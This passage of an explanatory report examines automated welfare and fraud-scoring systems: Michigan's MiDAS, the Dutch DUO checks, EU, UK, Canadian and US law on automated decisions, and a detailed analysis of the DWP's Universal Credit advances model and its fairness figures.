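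The pilot is strong evidence that this model failed to meet the city's aims for it. It can't settle whether a city should score all its welfare applicants, because the council would have objected to an accurate model too. The critics have a good case that the city should have answered that question before it spent four years developing the model. But ending Smart Check sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had just found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. By the time of the 2025 story, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

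### Michigan's fraud findings

Stopping a system does not help the people it has already harmed. In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that by then people had lost wages, tax refunds and homes, and some had gone bankrupt.

The agency first re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). After a member of Congress demanded a review of all the cases, the agency went on to the rest. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for findings that nobody had appealed:

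| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

The 93% error rate that Carr and others give for the system comes from the partial review. Applying that rate to all 62,784 cases would give about 58,000 reversals, but the true number was about 44,000.

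A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. That distinction matters a great deal to someone facing a fraud penalty. But the agency was reviewing its own decisions, and an independent reviewer might have reversed more of them.

Staff reversed 44% of the investigators' findings, compared with 85% of the computer's. We can't use this difference to measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency chose which cases to refer to them.

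The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. Compensation for the wider harm took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, the state agreed to pay $20 million in 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. A 2019 court ruling limited the settlement to people whose money, such as a tax refund, the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022).

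### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO's formula affected more than 350,000 students, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). DUO had drawn random samples in 2014 and 2017 that could have revealed part of the problem, but nobody used them to correct the formula. A later analysis of those years found that age and type of education were poor predictors of misuse, and that distance from the parents' home had some predictive value only for certain distances and for students in higher education.

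In November 2024, the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment order that had followed from these checks since 2012. About 10,000 students were due refunds, at a cost of €47 million plus €14 million for administration. DUO couldn't re-examine its cases one by one, as Michigan had, because it could not establish years later where a student had really lived. The ministry also expected courts to reject the evidence from home visits, since DUO had chosen whom to visit in a discriminatory way.

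Some students who did cheat will therefore get their money back. The ministry called this undesirable but accepted it. DUO began reversing the decisions in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028.

A separate scheme will pay damages. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out its terms:

| Students | Number | Offer | Who makes the first move |
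|---|---|---|---|
| Visited but not penalised, 2012–2023 | About 12,000 | €500 | DUO |
| Visited and penalised, 2012–2023 | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment | DUO |
| Visited during trials of the method, 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | Same amounts, depending on whether DUO penalised them | The student |

The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030, so a student whom DUO fined in 2012 could wait 18 years. In *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), a member of parliament objected to the €2,000 payments for students who had been fined. Students have objected to DUO handling the claims itself. The ministry argues that this is more efficient and has set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

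### Who comes forward

An institution can wait for people to ask for redress, or it can search its own records for them. In both countries, searching found far more people:

| | Found by waiting | Found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | 4,955 cases resolved on appeal | About 44,000 more findings reversed |
| Michigan settlement | 3,206 people filed claims | 8,205 eligible people identified |
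| Dutch grant penalties, November 2024 | 23 requests to reopen a case and about 80 pending cases | About 10,000 students |

If the Dutch government had waited for requests and lawsuits, it would have reached about 1% of the students it now plans to repay. More students would probably have come forward as the news spread, but those who had accepted a fine years earlier had little reason to suspect that the selection was unfair.

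People also struggle to challenge an accusation they don't understand. A state audit found that Michigan's unemployment agency needed to explain better why it had accused people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

A list of the people affected isn't enough if they still have to apply, as the Michigan settlement shows. The state and the claimants' lawyers had compiled the names of eligible people and the amounts they had lost. Claimants still had to submit a registration form by 5 April 2023 and a claim form by 14 April, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval* (2023). Only 39% of the eligible people filed a claim, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Some of the others may have felt that an earlier refund was enough,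 but people who had lost their homes were presumably among the hardest to reach by post.

The benefits office would face this problem with the 700 entitled people whose claims it cancelled because they didn't answer a letter. If it sends them another letter inviting them to apply for repayment, it will mostly hear from the people who are best at answering letters. It could instead search its files for every claim cancelled for lack of a reply, use documents and official records to check who was entitled, and pay what it owes into the account on file. If it can't settle a claim this way, it could telephone the person or send someone to visit.

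An agency can search for the people affected by past decisions only if it still has usable records. In 2024, the Dutch education minister could send personal apologies to only about 5,000 of the nearly 25,000 students selected for home visits, because DUO could no longer use the others' data. DUO has since found that some contact details are missing or out of date. It can't reliably identify the students from the 2009–2012 trials, so it will put a notice on its website and wait for them to come forward.

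## What the law requires

Most of the review programme described so far is voluntary. Laws on automated decisions usually require that a person can step in, but fewer require anyone to measure the outcomes of all decisions. A benefits office could have a person check every flagged file without error and still know nothing about its 1,200 missed cases.

### The EU's AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, lending, policing and public benefits. Some duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and others on the *deployer*, which uses it. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

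The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A fixed formula that officials wrote by hand may fall outside this definition, even if it affects many people.

The provider also says what the system is for. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes the Act's definition of intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". A provider could declare that its system predicts which claims officials will cancel, and the office would have to notice that this differs from the office's own purpose.

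The Act's rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness may not help much, because in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who knew that a system discriminated followed it as often as they followed a fair one. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors, and it doesn't generally require a person to check each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule doesn't apply to policing or border control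 if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers feedback loops. If a system continues to learn while in use, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. It isn't clear that this applies to a supplier that trains a new version every year on the previous year's confirmed flags, because each version stays fixed while officials use it, even though the feedback loop is the same. Article 10, which requires providers to look for bias in their data, should cover some of these cases.

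The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use of the system and alert the authorities. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

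If the instructions don't cover unflagged cases, a deployer can therefore follow them faithfully without sampling any. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That is a short time for anyone correcting past decisions. In 2017, Michigan was still reviewing fraud findings from a system it had started using in 2013.

The European Commission's *Article 72* is the closest the Act comes to ongoing review. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. It doesn't specify a random sample, independent reviewers or any count of missed cases. Providers also depend largely on data from deployers. A provider can't reopen a benefits office's files itself, so if the office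 examines only flagged claims, the provider's analysis will have the same selection bias.

Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, argues that the Act is essentially a product-safety law and leaves a gap for bias that emerges only in use. Article 72 narrows that gap, but how much depends on what data providers decide to collect. Deman also points out that the Act regulates technical bias, while existing equality law determines whether someone has suffered discrimination. A provider could therefore complete all its monitoring and still have sold a system whose use is unlawful.

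### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | Date the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
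| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

The new regulation didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 72. But the Commission explained, in a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Nobody yet has the duties that depend on those rules, including the ones in Article 72.

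The exemption for older systems could discourage corrections. Suppose a bank finds in 2029 that a credit model from 2026 is unfair to some applicants. The provider would have to meet all the high-risk requirements if it redesigned the model substantially, but not if it left the model alone. The exemption also covers copies sold after the deadline if their design is unchanged. The bank would still have to comply with equality and data protection law, but it would have no duty under the AI Act to look for the problem.

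The regulation also dropped a planned binding template for post-market monitoring. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems have to comply. A voluntary template lets providers adapt their monitoring to their own products, but it also makes it likely that suppliers of similar systems will publish figures that can't be compared with each other.

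### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An organisation can't compare its errors across ethnic groups if it doesn't know anyone's ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity and other "special category" data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use these data to find and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI.

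To meet the conditions, the organisation must show that it couldn't correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It has to pseudonymise the records, control access to them, and not let other parties see them. It must delete the records once it has corrected the bias or the normal retention period ends.

For deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. Its conditions also suit a one-off fairness test better than ongoing review. An office that deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a model will need to collect them again to check whether the correction lasted. The ban on access by other parties could also make it hard to use an outside auditor. Both conditions are justified, because a permanent file of claimants' ethnicity would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it.

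### A person in the decision under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

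Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an organisation can avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision, without having to show that this person corrects any errors. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Neither the article nor the ruling requires anyone to measure results. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding by itself, calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures against discriminatory effects.

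The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, doubts the value of simply adding a person to an automated decision. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people may lack the authority, knowledge or time to disagree with a system. It cites a risk tool that Durham police in England introduced in 2017. Officers formally decided whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they often followed the tool. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system decides by itself.

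The paper also calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An organisation would have to measure outcomes to know whether its oversight met that definition. But the paper doesn't interpret the law, so it doesn't establish a legal duty to measure them.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition on significant automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for special category data.

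The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The equivalent rules for police, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same words. They don't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how many errors a reviewer must catch.

The regulator's draft guidance fills in some of the detail, including that a person must review every decision. The consultation on it ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the regulator must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. That code could set a firmer expectation of sampling and error counts than the regulator's voluntary audit toolkit does.

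Many employers seem to fall short of even the existing test. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. That is too few employers to show how common the problem is nationally. But an employer that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved will also fail to offer the safeguards, so candidates get neither those nor meaningful review.

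### Canada's scheduled monitoring

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to requiring ongoing review. The Treasury Board, which sets administrative policy for the federal government, issued it in 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020. Before launching a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide alone, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

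At every level, the directive requires departments to test their data for bias before launch and monitor outcomes on a schedule. They must also publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives, which is a better standard than accuracy at predicting a target variable. But the directive lets departments choose the sampling method, so a department could monitor only the cases its system flagged. The directive also doesn't cover companies or provincial governments.

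### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The practices include testing before launch, human oversight, a way to appeal, and ongoing monitoring with periodic human review where feasible. Agencies can waive the requirements in some cases, and the memorandum doesn't bind private employers or lenders.

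Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' impact every year. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the law was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both the duty of care and the annual assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the remaining requirements are mainly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

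The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. Colorado's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Colorado's law is broader than the GDPR or the UK's rules in one respect. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" an important decision, so an employer can't avoid it just by having a manager approve the software's choice. But a rejected candidate who receives a notice can't tell from it whether the software rejects people like them more often. The annual assessments might have given the employer a reason to check.

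Other states may follow Colorado's retreat. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the retreat to complaints from industry and the federal government. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* also mentions a Trump administration executive order that challenges state AI laws. New York City still requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, but these audits don't measure errors.

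The strictest American rules on measurement are the sampling rules for food assistance and unemployment insurance, which aren't about AI at all.

### Checking each decision or measuring them all

| Rule | Must a person take part in each decision? | Must anyone measure results across decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but someone must be able to override the system | Yes, the provider, by a method it chooses |
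| GDPR, Article 22 | No, if an exception applies, but people can usually ask for one | No |
| UK data protection law | No, but people can ask for one | No |
| Canada's directive | Yes, at the two higher impact levels | Yes, on a schedule |
| US federal memorandum | No, but agencies must provide human oversight | Yes, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Colorado's new law | No, but it provides for human review | No annual assessment |
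| US food assistance sampling | The sampling rules don't cover this | Yes, from random samples of payments and refusals |

The argument for involving a person in each decision is that only that person can stop a mistake before it does harm. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight for this reason. A right to human intervention is also easy to explain, and people can use it without needing statistics.

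Reviewing unflagged applications is difficult because it takes so much staff time. If officials at the benefits office spent five minutes on each of its 95,000 unflagged applications, they would need about 7,900 hours a year, the work of roughly five full-time staff, and five minutes may not be enough to notice a false address. Spending two hours on each of 1,000 randomly chosen applications would take 2,000 hours. The office could then estimate how many wrongful claims it misses, but this would not help the people whose applications were not reviewed.

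Measurement raises a different cost problem, because a small organisation needs almost as large a sample as a large one. An employer that makes 500 decisions a year could review every one and still find too few errors to compare groups. Laws that require the same assessments from every organisation therefore burden small ones most. Byte Back (2026) lists the burden on Colorado businesses and uncertainty about how to comply among the main criticisms of the 2024 law. The EU regulation states that late standards made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

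These are good reasons to exempt small deployers from running their own samples, or to let them pool results through the supplier, as Article 72 could allow, though an average across 200 employers can hide the one where the system works badly. The reasons for an exemption are much weaker for a large benefits agency or bank, which makes enough decisions to measure its own errors and can spread the cost over all of them. American states already run such samples for food assistance.

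## A worked case: Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system much like the one in the benefits office. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance to live on until their first regular payment, and they repay it later. In the year to March 2025, the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. A machine learning model scores the requests before payment.

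The department used to check claimants' circumstances face to face before it paid an advance, but then it began taking requests online. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that auditors in 2020 found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The model is one of several controls that followed.

### From request to decision

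The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how the department has used the model since May 2022:

1. The model estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker.
3. The caseworker examines the evidence, for which the claimant may have to find extra documents, and approves or refuses the advance.
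4. The result goes back into the data from which developers retrain the model.

Caseworkers don't see the score, and nobody tells them that the model referred the request. They also receive a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk. So the department has two of the safeguards that an independent review needs, blinding and a random control sample. The blinding will work less well if low-risk requests are only a small share of what caseworkers receive.

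The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record for the tool, describes the target variable only as based on "historic Advances outcome data". That presumably means caseworkers' past decisions, including any mistakes. The department withheld the description of the training data on the grounds that publishing it could help fraudsters.

### The 2024–25 fairness assessment

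The Department for Work and Pensions published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. It gives each group's flag rate and hit rate as multiples of a comparison group's. The flag rate is how often the model referred the group's requests. The hit rate is how often caseworkers then refused payment on the referred requests, which the department counts as a correct referral.

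| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Referrals confirmed | Department's view of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
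| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

People over 65 account for only 0.1% of the requests in the data, so the department advises caution about their figures. They can get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from an older benefit. But chance is a poor explanation for a 49-fold difference, which was statistically significant in the department's own test. Age is one of the model's inputs, so the difference may arise because few people of that age were in the model's training data.

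Age was also the only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010 that the department measured. It knows claimants' dates of birth, but it learns their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation only from an optional questionnaire. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people gave an answer other than "prefer not to say", and the people the model referred fell short of that. (The department does not count nationality as protected, although the Act includes nationality in its definition of race.)

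The 70% rule is reasonable because the people who answer may differ from those who don't, but it means that the assessment can't detect racial or sex discrimination. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That is slightly overstated, because the department could publish a range that allows for the missing answers, as researchers did for New York's hiring audits, or telephone a random sample of claimants and ask.

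### Reading the pairs

The department checked whether the two ratios moved in the same direction. It called the result consistent if a group had more referrals and a higher share of them confirmed, or fewer referrals and a lower share confirmed.

This test is strange because the department assessed the result for couples as "good" on the grounds that they also had slightly fewer referrals, even though their hit rate was the worst among the larger groups relative to the comparison group. Suppose caseworkers refused 40 of every 100 referred requests from single people. At a ratio of 0.24, they would have refused fewer than 10 of every 100 from couples, so more than 90 of every 100 checks on couples would not have led to a refusal. A gap this large is at least a reason to examine borderline referrals.

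The model appears to have been faulty for people aged 55 to 65. It referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers confirmed a much smaller share of those referrals. The department accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for older claimants and promised to retrain it.

The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. The figure of 0.97 is not statistically different from 1, so the model treated the two groups alike by the outcome test, which compares hit rates. The department and the auditors both nevertheless describe the result as a sign of over-referral. The burden was still very unequal, because a request from a non-UK national was more than twice as likely as one from a UK national to go to a caseworker and turn out to be fine.

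The figures also don't show that non-UK nationals commit more fraud. Caseworkers refused about 2.2 times as large a share of all requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals (2.27 × 0.97), but they also reviewed 2.27 times as large a share. The department adds that fraudsters lie about who they are, so a false request may only appear to come from a particular group.

All of this assumes that caseworkers' refusals are correct. Suppose they receive 100 referrals from UK nationals, 30 of them fraudulent, and 100 from non-UK nationals, 20 of them fraudulent. They correctly refuse all 50 fraudulent requests, but they also refuse nine honest non-UK nationals whose foreign documents they can't verify. They have refused 30 UK nationals and 29 non-UK nationals, a ratio of 0.97, when the true ratio of fraudulent requests is 0.67. The published result would look the same if all 59 refusals had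 been correct.

To find out whether this happens, the department would need independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of refusals and approvals from each group. The fairness assessment describes no such check. Claimants can appeal, but they can also just submit a new request, so appeals probably reveal few of the mistakes. The assessment gives no figures for the fraud the model missed in each group, although the department includes the random low-risk requests partly to find it.

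### Is the model three times as effective?

The department's main evidence that the model works is a comparison with a control sample. The department builds this sample by combining random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's high-risk requests as in the control sample.

If "equal proportions" means half and half, the figure can't be a simple comparison. Let h be the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers refuse and l the share of low-risk ones. If the high-risk half of the sample is typical, the sample's refusal rate is (h + l)/2, and the ratio is

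h ÷ (h + l)/2 = 2h/(h + l)

This ratio equals 2 if caseworkers refuse no low-risk requests and is lower if they refuse any, so it cannot be 2.9.

The 2.9 figure has several possible explanations. The department may have weighted the sample to match all requests, as it should. "Equal proportions" may mean that it sampled the same percentage of each kind of request, which has the same effect without weights. Or caseworkers may have refused a smaller share of high-risk requests in the sample than they did in general, in which case something is wrong with the comparison. We can't tell from the published description which happened.

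The first two are the most charitable readings, and they have an awkward consequence. If the model's referrals are fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in general, then

share of fraud found = share of requests referred × 2.9

The department withholds the number of requests its model refers, but the figure for the over-65s gives a rough upper limit. The model can't have referred more than 100% of the over-65s, and it referred them 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, so it referred at most about 2% of that younger group. No other age group's rate was more than 2.8 times that of the 35 to 44 group, so the model referred fewer than 6% of all requests.

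On these readings, the model finds at most about 17% of the requests that caseworkers would refuse if they reviewed them all. Other fraud checks may stop some of the rest. A model that is three times as good as chance is a real achievement, but it can still miss more than four in five of the cases it is meant to find. Publishing three numbers (the share of requests referred and the refusal rates for high-risk and low-risk requests) would let readers calculate the percentage directly instead of inferring it.

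### Savings, costs and delays

The department wants the model to stop fraud and to spare honest claimants unnecessary checks. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, reports on the first aim in a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*. In three years, the model directly saved less than £5 million by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. The National Audit Office puts the saving at £4.4 million. Neither figure can be compared with the model's cost, because the department can't separate that cost from its other spending on data analysis.

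Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole have indirectly prevented far more fraud. This is plausible, since people who expect a check may not attempt fraud. The department estimates that advances fraud was between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen. If it did fall, the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the model rather than the other controls.

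The ranges are wide because the department infers them from its general statistics on benefit fraud. Schofield acknowledges that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" for advances and so can't say exactly what share of requests are fraudulent. The department does have experience with sampling. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the benefits it measured by sampling made up 91% of its benefit spending in 2025–26, and it could report that overpayments of Universal Credit had fallen from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending.

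It is odd that the department can't get a similar estimate for advances from its control sample. Caseworkers already examine random requests of both kinds, and weighting the results would show what share of all scored requests they would refuse. Perhaps the sample is too small, or a quick check before payment isn't thorough enough to count as a measurement. Either problem would also be a reason to be cautious about the 2.9 figure.

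On the second aim, the department reports that honest claimants suffer little. When staff approved a request that the model had referred, the median delay was one day, compared with none for requests that passed automatically. That is reassuring about the typical case, but it leaves out the people the check harmed most, who either gave up when asked for more documents or were wrongly refused by a caseworker. A median also doesn't show the longest waits, which could matter a great deal to someone with no money for food.

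Whether the model is proportionate depends largely on how many honest people it inconveniences for each fraud it stops. If caseworkers refused half of the claims it referred, there were 7,000 needless checks alongside the 7,000 refusals. If they refused one in ten, there were 63,000 needless checks. The fairness assessment reports only ratios between groups, so it is consistent with either figure.

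### Critics, auditors and the department's replies

Campaigners spent years getting this much information. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an earlier fairness analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that it found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had summarised the analysis in its annual accounts as raising no "immediate concerns". The Public Law Project also notes that the department admitted to MPs that an early pilot "did not work very well at first".

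Caroline Selman, a researcher at the charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The department replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call". People do make the final decision, which is important because a caseworker can stop the model from wrongly denying anyone an advance. But this doesn't answer the complaint about unequal referrals, because the claimant has already had to wait and find documents by the time a person decides.

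Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* goes further and calls on the department to pause any model with unexplained disparities. The case for pausing the advances model depends on what would replace it. Checking requests at random would spread the burden evenly but, if the 2.9 figure is right, staff would have to check nearly three times as many people to stop the same amount of fraud. More narrowly, the department could stop referring people over 65 on the model's score alone. This would affect very few requests and spare a group whose referrals are seldom confirmed.

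The National Audit Office takes a more favourable view. It calls data analytics a valuable tool and encourages the department to keep testing new methods, but notes that some groups face a disproportionate share of the demands for evidence. It also says that each retraining changes the model, so the department has to keep reassessing the model's fairness. The department has accepted this argument for ongoing review, at least on paper, and commits in its transparency record to retraining the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities.

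In August 2026, the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that officials visited the department, saw classified information and were assured that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens with protected rights faced no increased risk of disadvantage, and it took no further action.

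That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2024–25 figures. A model can refer non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals without using nationality, because other details of a claim may be linked to nationality. Knowing which inputs a model uses therefore gives less assurance than knowing what happens to the people it scores. The monitor may have seen evidence that explains the gap, newer results, or figures showing that EU citizens fare better than other non-UK nationals, two groups that the fairness assessment combines, but outsiders can't check because the evidence is secret.

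According to Trendall, the department had promised to describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment". It wrote to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, about that assessment in a letter dated 10 July, which the committee published on 3 September (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). The fairness results for 2024–25 predate both the letter and the promised retraining. To judge whether the retraining worked, MPs need the same pairs of ratios for the new version and the underlying refusal rates.

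In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This may be technically correct, since the advances model refers requests to a caseworker, not an investigator. But the reply gave none of the figures, and a reader who didn't know about the advances model could easily conclude that no such figures existed.

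### A model for choosing claims to review

The department is now testing AI on existing Universal Credit claims. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reports a trial of a model that identifies claims for Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether payments are correct. The department says staff will make all decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

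The programme has so far chosen most claims with simple rules. By March 2025, staff and contractors had reviewed 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million at a cost of about £358 million. In 2024–25, they found 20% of the reviewed claims to be incorrect. The department had expected 24%, which was also the rate it found that year in a random sample of claims, so the targeted reviews appear to have found incorrect claims less often than random selection would have.

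The department told the National Audit Office that the two figures aren't comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while reviewers look for larger ones. That explanation is reasonable, and the department could test it, because the programme also reviews some claims at random to catch new kinds of error. If the same staff apply the same definition of an error to these claims and to the ones the rules select, the department could measure how much better the rules are than chance, and later how much better the new model is than the rules.

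The trial also needs a carefully defined target variable. Claimants under review have two weeks to provide evidence, and the department may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. If it records those suspensions as incorrect claims and trains the model on them, it will repeat the benefits office's mistake with unanswered letters.
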